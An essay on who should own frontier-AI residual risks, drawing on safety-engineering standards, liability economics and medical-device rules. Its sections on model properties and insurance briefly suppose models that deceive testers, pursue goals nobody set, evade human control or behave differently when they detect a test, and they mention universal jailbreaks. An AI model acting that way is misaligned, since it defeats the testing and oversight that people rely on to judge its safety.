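# Residual risks beyond an AI developer's control, and who should own them

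## What residual risk is and what it means to own it

Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures are in place. Every product has some. People still die in cars with good brakes and airbags, and a medicine at the correct dose still harms a few patients. Engineers have managed residual risk for decades in machinery, aviation and nuclear power. Since about 2024, researchers and companies have been trying to apply their methods to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day.

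The company that trains a frontier model, its developer, can remove a good deal of risk by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, testing it before release, and filtering its inputs and outputs. Some risk remains, and part of it comes from other people. Some users want to do harm. Other organisations, called deployers, build the model into products that the developer never inspects. Many developers and users together can also cause changes, such as in the job market, that nobody could attribute to any one model. Someone has to decide whether these risks are worth taking, monitor them, and pay for any harm that results. The responsible party can vary from case to case and need not be the developer.

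### Hazard, harm and risk

The usual vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, which two international standards bodies issue for the committees that draft safety standards. Guide 51 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. That probability depends on people's exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm. Residual risk is the risk that remains after risk reduction measures are in place.

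With household bleach, the caustic liquid is the hazard and a burned throat is the harm. The risk depends on how many homes with small children keep a bottle, how often a child gets one open, and how fast an adult steps in. The maker can sell a weaker solution, fit a cap that children struggle with, and print a warning. Guide 51 ranks measures in that order, with inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users, because guards fail or people defeat them, and people ignore instructions. Even with all three measures, a few children will still drink bleach, and this remaining risk is the residual risk.

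A child drinking bleach is also foreseeable misuse, which Guide 51 defines as use the supplier did not intend but which can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". Drafters of standards must consider such misuse alongside the intended use, so a maker who follows such a standard can't dismiss it as the customer's fault.

Residual risk depends on whose measures are counted. Guide 51 includes training, supervision and the organisation of work among the measures that reduce risk, and whoever uses the product controls those. The customer therefore starts with the risk that remains after the maker's measures. In the same way, the deployer of a frontier model starts with the developer's residual risk.

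Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". So a product can be safe and still carry residual risk, and the maker is not the only one entitled to decide what is tolerable. The definition of harm is more of a problem for AI, because it covers health, property and the environment but leaves out lost jobs or a general loss of trust in photographs, however large. Safety engineers increasingly count some psychological harm, but anyone who applies Guide 51 to the broad social effects of AI has to widen the definition first.

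### Safety cases, marginal risk and total risk

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a case for an AI model open to anyone with a free online account, with an automated monitor that passes suspected violations to staff. The objective is to keep the yearly probability of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries to, and the evidence consists of capability tests, expert consultation and a report from outside testers. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration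 and don't claim that such a case would be sound.

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it isn't capable of helping with serious harm, and this argument doesn't require predicting what users will do. Once the model is capable enough, the developer has to argue from its safeguards instead, and that argument depends partly on how users behave. The developer also has to settle what "causing" harm means when a person misuses the system, a question the argument from incapacity can leave open.

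Much of the debate about releasing models is about marginal risk, the risk that one model adds to what would exist without it. Total risk is the risk society faces from all models and all other sources. In an invented example, criminals with existing tools break into 1,000 companies a year, and a new model would raise the number to 1,020. The model's marginal risk is 20 break-ins a year, and the total risk is 1,020. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the added risk as minimal if an open model only repeats what is already cheap and available elsewhere.

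Marginal risk is the right measure of how much difference one release makes, but it has two defects as a rule for a whole industry. First, small increases compound. If every developer may release a model that raises the risk by up to 5% over whatever is already on the market, ten successive releases can each pass the test and together raise the total by 63%. Second, if two companies release equally dangerous models in the same week, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change nothing, because the other would still be there. Each model has a marginal risk of zero, although together they account for the whole increase.

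Developers do reason this way. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework formally allows the company to justify deployment decisions by the marginal increase in risk relative to competitors. Estimates of marginal risk also go out of date. In *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cited work they had done with others as showing that open models added little risk in one area of cybersecurity, automated detection of software flaws. By June 2026 Anthropic was putting strong safeguards around a new model specifically to limit its misuse for cybersecurity tasks.

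### Three kinds of risk that design does not reach

Deliberate misuse is the most familiar residual risk. A user wants to defraud people or break into a network and asks the model for help. The developer can make this harder, but the intention is the user's, and a determined user will rephrase the request, split it into innocent-looking parts or go to another model.

Other risks appear only when a deployer has built the model into a larger system. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call the safety of a system in its context of use "downstream" safety. For a self-driving car, that context includes the road layout and speed limits. "Upstream" safety concerns the model apart from any particular application, for example whether it could evade human control or would explain how to make a bomb. Traditional safety engineering deals with downstream safety, while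 work on frontier AI typically deals with upstream safety. Suppose a model gets one drug dose in 500 wrong. This is a nuisance in a tool that writes practice questions for pharmacy students, but in a tool that fills in hospital prescriptions with no pharmacist checking them, it will eventually kill someone. The developer may not know which of the two its customer has built.

Other residual risks add up across many users and developers. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that because any image or video might now be AI-generated, realism no longer shows that a picture is authentic, and everyone has to change how they judge what they see online. No single image generator caused this, and withdrawing one would not undo it. Risks to the labour market accumulate in the same way.

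This division differs a little from the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis of the scientific evidence for policymakers. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists the report's categories as malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use and systemic risks correspond roughly to misuse and to the effects that add up. Malfunctions can arise in training or in integration. If a model deceives the people testing it, the fault arose in training, and the developer has to deal with it, however hard that is. If a model performs as documented but a deployer has left out an obvious check, the failure belongs at least partly to the integration. Real cases will also mix the kinds, as when a fraudster works through a company's customer-service bot.

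### The argument that safety is not a property of a model

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay makes the best-known argument for why model design cannot prevent misuse. They start with phishing, in which a criminal sends a message that lures someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email itself is ordinary, and might just remind the recipient of an urgent deadline and ask for a click. The malicious content is on the web page or in the attachment, and the model that drafts the email has no access to either. So a developer can stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all, which would rule out marketing and many other legitimate uses.

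Whether an output does harm often depends on facts outside the request, and the attacker controls which of those facts reach the model. Any rule based on the request alone will therefore block some legitimate users and let some attackers through, however strict the developer makes it. This weakness is different from jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into breaking its own rules. A model that never broke its rules would still write the email. Disinformation poses the same problem, because a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading posts did about 50 times as much as false ones to increase vaccine hesitancy.

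They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly at the places where attackers use the output. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses. They make an exception for content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated sexual images of children, and they still see some value in testing and training models for safety.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect their argument to apply less strongly to accidents, bias and other failures than to misuse, but they don't work the point out. In the comments at AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that carried the essay, one reader asked about a model that does something malicious without any user requesting it. Another complained that the essay conflates the claim that good model properties are not enough for safety with the claim that model properties cannot be a source of danger. That complaint seems right, because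 the phishing example supports the first claim but is irrelevant to the second. A tendency to deceive testers, or to pursue a goal nobody set, would be present in every deployment of the model, and no email scanner would catch it. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) concludes that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and that one has to work out which case by case.

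Even for misuse, the argument depends on the model having little context, and that can change. The email example assumes that the model does one step of the attack and a human does the rest. An AI agent that writes the email, builds the fake login page and sends out the link has the missing context, though a careful attacker could still divide the work among several accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that detecting misuse afterwards is much easier than preventing it in the moment, because an account may have made hundreds of queries and a human analyst can read them together. A developer can also check who its customers are, which is harder to fake than a plausible story in a prompt. The developer takes these measures outside the model, so they fit the essay's thesis, but they also show that a risk that can't be addressed within the model may still be within the developer's control.

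### Four meanings of "own"

In safety engineering, the "risk owner" is typically whoever decides whether to accept a residual risk or spend more on reducing it, and Feakins and colleagues use the term this way. In everyday talk about AI, "owning" a risk may mean reducing it (making harm less likely or less severe), accepting it (deciding that the remaining risk is worth taking), watching it (finding out after release whether the estimates were right), or paying for the harm.

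When a prescription painkiller causes stomach bleeding in a small share of patients, no single party owns that risk, but it is fairly clear who reduces it, who accepts it, who monitors it and who pays for the harm. The manufacturer reduces the risk when it chooses the dose and the coating. A medicines regulator accepts the remaining risk on behalf of the public when it lets the drug onto the market, and a doctor and a patient then accept it for that patient. Doctors and patients report bleeding, and the manufacturer and the regulator look for patterns in the reports. When a patient does bleed, a health service, an insurer or the patient may pay the costs, and the manufacturer may have to pay if a court finds the drug defective or the warning inadequate.

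*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) excludes risk transfer and acceptance from what it calls mitigation, because neither reduces harm. If a developer buys insurance, someone else pays for the harm, but just as many people get hurt unless the insurer insists on precautions. Similarly, a developer that writes "we accept this risk" in a safety document has recorded a decision but hasn't reduced the harm.

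A developer that accepts a residual risk may be accepting a risk to other people. In an example from Feakins and colleagues, a developer trains a model on human feedback to make it less harmful, and accepts that this training can increase sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Users bear that risk. Elsewhere in the same paper, regulators, users and developers together decide how much residual risk to tolerate, which is closer to Guide 51 and its reference to the values of society. The two passages are hard to reconcile without asking, in each case, whose risk the owner is accepting.

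Under these four questions, Narayanan and Kapoor still hold developers partly responsible, even though they argue that "safety is not a model property." They would have email providers and online platforms do much of the work of reducing risk, require anyone who hosts a model to watch for misuse and report it, and have developers pay part of the social cost, because developers also profit from the beneficial uses. In 2024 they saw no legal way to make developers pay. Liability remains unsettled. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes in its commentary on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that harms are difficult to trace to specific design choices and that responsibility is spread over several actors.

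### What a developer still decides

A developer can still influence a risk that it cannot design away. It chooses whether to release a model, who gets access, how to monitor its use, and whether to withdraw it. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of those who build it and the societies that govern it. Amodei runs Anthropic and has an interest in presenting its choices as the ones that matter, but the company's record shows that it made all four kinds of choice in 2026.

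Anthropic first gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations, then released Fable, which has the same underlying capabilities but more guardrails, for general use (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any company at present, and that someone would likely eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It therefore added monitoring and began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks, which somewhat hurt its relations with those customers. In the terms used above, Anthropic had reduced the risk, was monitoring it, and had accepted what remained.

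The US government had not, and on June 12, 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Seeing no other way to comply, the company switched the models off for every customer. Access to Fable returned about two weeks later. The dispute was partly about facts. Anthropic understood the order to rest on a narrow jailbreak and argued that other public models could find the same minor flaws, which is an argument from marginal risk. The two sides also disagreed about who gets to accept a residual risk when the model has hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic conceded that government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a transparent process set out in statute, but objected that this order had not followed one. In November the company voluntarily made the bluntest of the four choices, pausing the general release of new advanced models so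 that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

These levers work better on some kinds of risk than others. Selective access and monitoring directly target misuse. They help less with integration, since a developer may learn little from query logs about the hospital system or payment software that uses its model. Unless other companies follow, one company's restraint does little to reduce effects that add up across the industry.

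The levers also depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, so the developer cannot switch it off and has no central log of its use. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* uses DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from China, to explain why comparing a model with existing tools on release day does not settle how much harm may follow: better reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can still jailbreak the model, and others can weaken its protections through further training. A developer that publishes its weights makes all four choices on the day of release, including giving up the ability to withdraw the model.

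## Economic theory: which party should bear a risk that several parties create

Developers, deployers and users can each reduce most residual risks. Economists who study accident law ask which of them should pay when harm occurs, mainly because whoever expects to pay has a reason to prevent it. So of the four duties, the theory is largely about how paying for harm affects reducing risk. Compensating victims is another aim, and it sometimes conflicts with prevention.

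### The Hand formula

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from an accident in New York harbour. On January 4, 1944, a deckhand from a tug and an employee of the company that had chartered the tug adjusted the ropes holding a row of six barges to a Manhattan pier, and the row broke loose almost at once. One barge, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it, and it sank with its cargo of flour. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak because the barge's attendant had gone ashore the previous afternoon.

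In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand asked whether the owner of a barge that broke loose and sank should have kept an attendant on board. He said this depended on the probability that a barge breaks loose (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who leaves out a precaution is negligent if B is less than P times L. Hand held that an attendant should have been aboard during daylight working hours, unless he had an excuse, because crews were constantly moving barges in a hurry in the crowded wartime harbour. The tug's owner and the charterer shared the damage from the collision, which an attendant could not have prevented. The barge's owner bore a third of the damage from the sinking because an attendant could have prevented it, and the other two each bore a third.

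Economists apply the formula to each extra precaution, comparing its cost with the expected loss it removes. Steven Shavell, the Harvard economist who did much of the formal work, writes the total cost of an accident risk as x + p(x)L in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), where x is the cost of care and p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care. The efficient level of care minimizes this sum. At that level, one more dollar of care would reduce the expected loss by one dollar.

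Suppose a company deploys a frontier model in a payments system, with a 4% chance each year of a failure that costs outsiders $500 million. The model's developer can cut that probability by 2 percentage points for $2 million a year, and the deployer can cut it by 1 point for $1 million a year.

| Who acts | Yearly probability | Expected loss ($m) | Cost of precautions ($m) | Total ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
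| Neither | 4% | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Deployer only | 3% | 15 | 1 | 16 |
| Developer only | 2% | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Both | 1% | 5 | 3 | 8 |

Under Hand's test, both companies should take their precautions, since the developer's costs $2 million and removes $10 million of expected loss, and the deployer's costs $1 million and removes $5 million. An expected loss of $5 million a year then remains, and neither company can take any further precaution against it.

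Under negligence, a company pays only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. If both companies take their precautions, neither pays, and the victims bear the remaining $5 million. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes whether or not it took care, so the companies bear the $5 million instead. How well this works depends on which company is liable. If the developer alone is liable, it bears the whole $5 million, and the deployer has no reason of its own to spend $1 million on its precaution. If each pays half of any loss, the developer's precaution saves it $5 million and the deployer's saves it $2.5 million, so both still take their precautions.

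Guerra, Parisi and Pi propose a mixed rule for accidents caused by robots. Operators and victims pay for accidents caused by their own negligence, and the manufacturer pays for the rest. Parisi writes in *Liability or no liability* that the manufacturer would pay even without a defect or malfunction. Under this rule, the deployer in the example would spend its $1 million to avoid liability, and the developer would bear the $5 million.

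### Calabresi's cheapest cost avoider

Virtually every society permits some activities that are certain to cause accidents, because it values them. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the market prices of these activities should reflect what the accidents cost. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) offered courts a rule for applying this idea. Hand's test requires a judge to estimate B, P and L and decide whether a precaution was worth its cost, whereas this rule requires the judge to decide only which party was better placed to make that comparison and act on it. That party, the "cheapest cost avoider", bears the loss and is then free to buy the precaution or run the risk.

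Under Hand's test, a court decides which risks a company may reasonably take, while Calabresi's test leaves that decision to whoever will have to pay if harm results. Calabresi's test is attractive for frontier AI because a judge would struggle to say whether another month of safety testing was worth the delay.

Calabresi's rule works best when the precautions are alternatives. If the developer and the deployer could each install the same fraud filter, having both do so would be wasteful, and the law should put the loss on whichever can do it for less. The rule is harder to apply in the payments example, because both precautions are worth taking and each costs $1 million per point, so neither company is the cheaper avoider. Putting the loss on one company still works if it can bargain with the other. A developer that bears the whole loss gains $5 million from the deployer's $1 million precaution,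 so it can offer the deployer a discount for taking it or make it a condition of use. Such bargaining doesn't work with fraudsters, who accept the developer's terms but ignore them, or with bystanders, who have no contract with anyone.

### How much of the activity to do

A company can reduce harm by being more careful or by doing less. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, showed that the two liability rules affect these choices differently. If the company takes care x and does an amount y of the activity, the activity is worth a(x, y) to the company and causes expected losses of y·l(x), so its value to society is a(x, y) − y·l(x). Under strict liability the company pays for the losses, so what is best for the company is also best for society. Under negligence, a company that takes due care pays nothing and chooses y as though the expected losses were zero.

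Shavell uses driving as an example. Careful drivers who owe nothing for the accidents they still cause will make trips that matter little to them. Careful taxi firms under the same rule will set fares that leave out the cost of harm to pedestrians, so people will take too many taxis.

Suppose the payments system is worth $4 million a year to everyone who makes or uses it, after the cost of both precautions. Outsiders still bear an expected loss of $5 million. Under negligence, the system stays in operation and society loses $1 million a year. Under strict liability, the two companies would be better off closing it. The choice of rule matters most for residual risk in cases like this, because that risk by definition remains after everyone has taken care. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, points out in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) that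 current US law does not count declining to build or deploy an AI system as a reasonable precaution. Negligence law can therefore push a developer to release a model more carefully, but it has little effect on whether the developer releases it.

Strict liability has less of an advantage when the victims are customers who understand the risk. In Shavell's restaurant example, diners who know the odds of food poisoning factor them into the price of a meal and eat out the right amount under either rule. If they underestimate the odds, only strict liability makes the price they see reflect the risk. And if the victims' own behaviour affects the number of accidents, no liability rule can get everyone's activity level right, because that would require injurers and victims each to bear the entire loss. Shavell notes that adding a tax on the injurer's activity to a negligence rule could solve the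 problem.

Strict liability also creates more claims, which are expensive. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) report that each dollar the American liability system moves to the victim of a product accident costs, on average, more than a dollar in legal expenses. If the payments system were worth $8 million a year instead of $4 million, it would stay open under both rules with the same precautions. Strict liability would then move $5 million a year to victims and cost more than $5 million in legal expenses, without changing anyone's behaviour. Polinsky and Shavell are most sceptical of liability where market forces and regulation already push firms to make the product safe, but market forces do little for strangers harmed by a model they never chose to use.

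### When the developer cannot pay

All of this assumes that the liable party can pay for the harm. Suppose the developer has only $50 million in assets. Its precaution still lowers the chance of a failure by 2 percentage points, but under strict liability the developer can lose at most $50 million in a failure, so the precaution saves it $1 million a year and costs it $2 million. The developer therefore doesn't take the precaution, although it would reduce expected losses by $10 million, a net gain to society of $8 million. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay in full "judgment-proof".

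Shavell's 1986 paper shows that the problem is milder under negligence. In the example, a strictly liable developer takes its $2 million precaution only if it has at least $100 million, because 2% of that is $2 million. Under negligence, taking the precaution frees the developer from liability. If the deployer has done its part, a careless developer faces a 3% chance of losing all its assets, so the $2 million is worth spending once it has about $67 million. A developer with $80 million would therefore take care under negligence but not under strict liability. Policymakers face a trade-off, because negligence does more to make poorly funded companies careful, while strict liability does more to make well-funded ones consider whether the activity is worthwhile.

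Poorly funded companies have little reason to insure voluntarily. If the developer with $50 million bought full cover, nine-tenths of its premium would pay for losses it would not otherwise bear. One answer is to make insurance compulsory. With the deployer's precaution in place, a fair premium for $500 million of cover is $5 million a year if the developer takes its own precaution and $15 million if it does not. An insurer that can check whether the developer has taken its precaution will charge accordingly, so the developer will spend $2 million on the precaution to save $10 million in premiums.

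If the insurer cannot check how much care a developer takes, compulsory insurance makes things worse. The developer pays the same premium however careful it is and has nothing to lose in an accident, so Shavell's model predicts that it will take no care at all. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that requiring companies to hold a minimum level of assets may then work better, though it also shuts out some companies whose activity is worth having. Which approach suits AI depends partly on what an insurer can observe. It could verify that a developer runs a misuse monitor and employs people to read the alerts, but it would find it much harder to tell whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test.

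### Weil's proposal for uninsurable risks

The largest AI developers could pay $500 million, so for them this problem arises only in much bigger disasters. Writing in the magazine Noema, Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company and exceed any plausible insurance policy, so the company has no financial reason to care whether a disaster could be even worse than that. Weil thinks most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for developers and their insurers to cover.

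He would have courts or legislatures apply strict liability to some AI harms, and he would require insurance coverage that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. His most original proposal concerns punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. When a developer causes a harm small enough to pay for, and that harm shares causes with a possible uninsurable disaster, the court would also charge the developer for the risk of that disaster before it happens.

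For illustration, suppose that a developer's weak security causes a $10 million incident about once every ten years and creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a $1 trillion disaster. The disaster has an expected cost of $100 million a year, almost none of which the developer would pay. To make the developer bear that cost, a court would have to add about $1 billion to the award each time the small incident occurred. If the small incident occurred only once in a thousand years, the court would have to add $100 billion, which the developer might also be unable to pay.

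Weil concedes that the scheme would not work well if developers expect few such "warning shots", and that it could tempt them to prevent the small incidents without reducing the large risk. He would therefore award the extra damages only to the extent that the cheapest way of preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk. That seems right in principle, but someone would have to estimate how much the precaution reduces the risk of a disaster that has never happened, and the parties would fight over the estimate.

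The proposal also faces legal obstacles. American courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that has not occurred, so he expects this part to need legislation. Strict liability would be easier to adopt because courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities. They generally require such an activity to be uncommon as well as dangerous, but Shavell argues against this restriction in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018). Using a frontier model is now common, although training one is still uncommon.

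### Criminals, untraceable harm and collective risks

Criminals are especially hard to deter through liability because they hide, often have no money, and in many cases have already decided to risk prison. In *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, Hay and Spier (2005) ask whether the maker of a dangerous product, such as a gun, should pay instead. They argue that it should not if users can pay for the harm they do, because those users will take care and demand safe products. If users cannot pay in full, Hay and Spier favour making them pay what they can and charging the manufacturer for the rest. The manufacturer then has a reason to make the product safer, and the product's price reflects the harm.

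Holding the developer liable can backfire when users differ. Suppose 1,000 people subscribe to a model, and 10 of them are fraudsters who each do $10,000 of damage a year. A developer liable for the damage has to raise its price by $100 a year. The fraudsters stay, because they earn far more than that. If half the honest users leave, the remaining 500 or so subscribers share the same cost, and the surcharge rises to roughly $200. Hay and Spier warn of "disastrous consequences" when harmful users are less sensitive to price than harmless ones, and fraudsters probably are.

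But in that part of their model the seller can neither tell the two groups apart nor make the product safer. A developer that hosts its own model can do some of both, by checking identities, watching for suspicious patterns and closing accounts. Hay and Spier contrast manufacturers, who typically lose control at the point of sale, with employers, who supervise their staff and can dismiss them. A developer that hosts its model falls somewhere between the two. The developer of an open-weight model is much like the gun maker, and making it pay for misuse would mostly affect what it releases.

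Harm that victims can't trace is a different problem, and it affects rich developers as well as poor ones. If victims of the payments failure could identify the responsible model only one time in ten, the developer's $2 million precaution would save it only a tenth of $10 million, which is again $1 million. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists the chance of escaping a lawsuit and the inability to pay among the factors that determine the choice between liability and regulation. Economists have tended to think that negligence works better than strict liability for both problems, but Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, argue that it can also work worse. In principle a court could restore the incentive by multiplying damages by ten, but only if some lawsuits succeed. A person who can't find a first job because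 many employers have adopted many different models has nobody in particular to sue.

Even when everyone knows which companies created a risk, dividing liability among them weakens each one's incentive to reduce it. Suppose ten equal developers contribute to some harm and a court charges them by market share. A developer that spends $2 million to remove $10 million of expected harm lowers its own expected liability by only $1 million, and its rivals save the other $9 million. A developer whose own marginal risk is close to zero can also argue in court that it did not cause the harm.

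Negligence law helps a little here, because a court can find an industry's common practice negligent. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio. Going without one was common practice, but the court still found a breach of duty because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost. Similarly, a court could find that every AI developer tests too little. It could not easily find that ten careful developers are together moving too fast, because negligence concerns the level of care and not the amount of activity. Addressing their combined pace would take regulation or something like Shavell's tax on the activity, and whoever set the tax would first have to estimate the harm.

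Weil's own argument depends on his expectation that victims will be able to trace many AI harms to a particular system and company, unlike the diffuse harm from greenhouse gases. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replied to three other scholars who had described tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, as mainly a gap-filler until regulation arrives. He argued that tort law directly addresses the core problem of frontier AI. His case is strong for accidents with an identifiable source, but the gap-filler view looks more accurate for effects that add up across an industry, and liability may not even fill the gap there.

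### The moral crumple zone

The economic argument for assigning a risk to someone depends on that person being able to reduce it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes human operators who have limited control over an automated system but take the blame when it fails. Elish compares them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the blame they absorb protects the system's reputation.

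One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank and reached the wrong conclusion. Plant managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident.

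In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Federal investigators later reported that the car's software had misclassified the pedestrian, and that Uber's system disabled the Volvo's built-in automatic braking while the car was driving itself. The driver had apparently been looking down, so she bore some of the blame. But other people's decisions had made her the last safeguard, and Elish cites decades of research showing that people who monitor automation lose attention and skill.

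Elish does not think every automated system produces this effect. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, people blamed the software and its manufacturer. The technician had no way to know anything was wrong, and investigators had spent months on the case before it drew publicity. Elish writes about public blame rather than legal liability, though she argues that blame can influence liability.

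The danger for AI is that a contract can easily create a crumple zone. A developer's terms may require a human to review every output, and a deployer may comply by giving one clerk 2,000 decisions a day to approve. The clerk has about 15 seconds for each decision and cannot see how the model reached it, so she is not the cheapest cost avoider, even though she can stop a bad decision with a single click. Holding her responsible would barely change the probability of harm, and she could not pay for the harm. Courts can avoid this mistake if they apply all of Calabresi's test, under which the party that bears the risk must be able to act on the comparison of costs as well as make it.

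## Written rules for products: medical devices, cars and aircraft

Safety standards are meant to settle in advance which risks a manufacturer may leave to the people who use its product. Committees of engineers write them, and companies usually follow them voluntarily, though regulators and customers often insist on them. The standards cover reducing, accepting and monitoring risks, but courts mostly decide who pays.

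### Design first, then protection, then information

Guide 51's order of measures recurs in many industries, and EU law requires it for medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) requires a manufacturer to first reduce risks as far as possible through design and manufacture, then add protection, such as alarms, against the risks it cannot eliminate, and finally provide warnings and, where appropriate, training. Under ISO/IEC Guide 51, information must never substitute for the other measures, so a manufacturer can't skip a feasible design change because a label is cheaper.

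ISO's *Medical devices* (2020), a guidance document that India's standards body also publishes as BIS (2020), includes examples like these:

| Device and danger | Safe design | Protection | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-use syringe: infection from reuse on another patient | Syringe destroys itself after use | Clear sign of first use | Warning against reuse |
| Ventilator: software failure raises air pressure in the airway | Blower that cannot produce high pressure | Over-pressure valve | Instruction to use only the maker's breathing hose |
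| X-ray machine: stray radiation reaches staff | Not feasible | Lead shields and aprons | Radiation levels around the machine |

A syringe that destroys itself after one use leaves almost no risk of reuse. If the maker only prints a warning, a nurse decides whether to reuse the syringe, and the next patient bears the risk without any say. X-ray machines always scatter some radiation, so their makers must first provide shields and aprons, and the hospital must then make sure its staff use them.

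ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision of the main standard for machine designers, distinguishes the risk that remains after the designer's measures from the risk that remains after the user has also taken measures. A newer draft from July 2026 keeps the distinction, according to Certifico's *ISO/DIS 12100.3 / DIS ballot initiated 20.07.2026* (2026). The designer's job includes writing the instructions, but these reduce risk only if the user follows them. A designer can therefore comply fully with the standard without knowing how dangerous the machine will be in a particular factory.

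### Medical devices under ISO 14971

The main risk standard for medical devices, ISO 14971 (*Medical devices*, 2019), requires manufacturers to have criteria for acceptable risk but does not set the level. The company derives its criteria from a policy adopted by top management, taking account of regulations, the state of the art and the known concerns of other parties. The ISO guidance advises companies to fix the criteria before they assess any risks, so that the results don't influence the criteria. The manufacturer thus accepts the residual risk of putting the device on the market, within the limits of the law. The standard leaves doctors and patients to decide whether to use the device on a particular patient.

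The manufacturer's estimate of a risk includes what users do. In an example from the BIS guidance, a live wire runs beneath the cover of a device. The insulation has a 1 in 100 chance of cracking and then a 1 in 10 chance of falling off. The user has a 1 in 10 chance of turning the device on in a way that makes the wire live, and a 1 in 10 chance of removing the cover. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 100,000 chance that someone is exposed to the live wire. If 1 in 1,000 of those people dies, the probability of death is 1 in 100 million.

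This kind of calculation works only if people open covers at a reasonably stable rate. The guidance lists sabotage, tampering and software failure among the risks whose probability is hard to estimate. If no estimate is possible, the manufacturer should judge the risk by its severity alone and focus on preventing the dangerous situation entirely. An AI developer that applied this rule to requests for help with biological weapons could not defend weak safeguards by guessing that few users would ask.

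Manufacturers must also plan for foreseeable misuse, even when it is intentional. The ISO guidance describes a single-use device whose maker has printed warnings against reuse. User tests show that people understand the warnings, but that some will probably reuse the device anyway. Clear warnings are therefore not enough, and the maker has to assess the risk of reuse like any other risk and may have to change more than the labels and controls.

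It is less clear how far this duty covers deliberate harm. Van Vroonhoven's *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971* says manufacturers can usually leave out sabotage because they cannot reasonably foresee it, but makes an exception for hacking, which is foreseeable. The machinery draft excludes any misuse that is illegal or not readily predictable, although designers must still consider cyber threats that affect safety. These tests give different answers for AI. Fraud with a chatbot is easy to foresee, so the first test would make it the developer's concern, but the machinery draft would exclude most of it because it is illegal.

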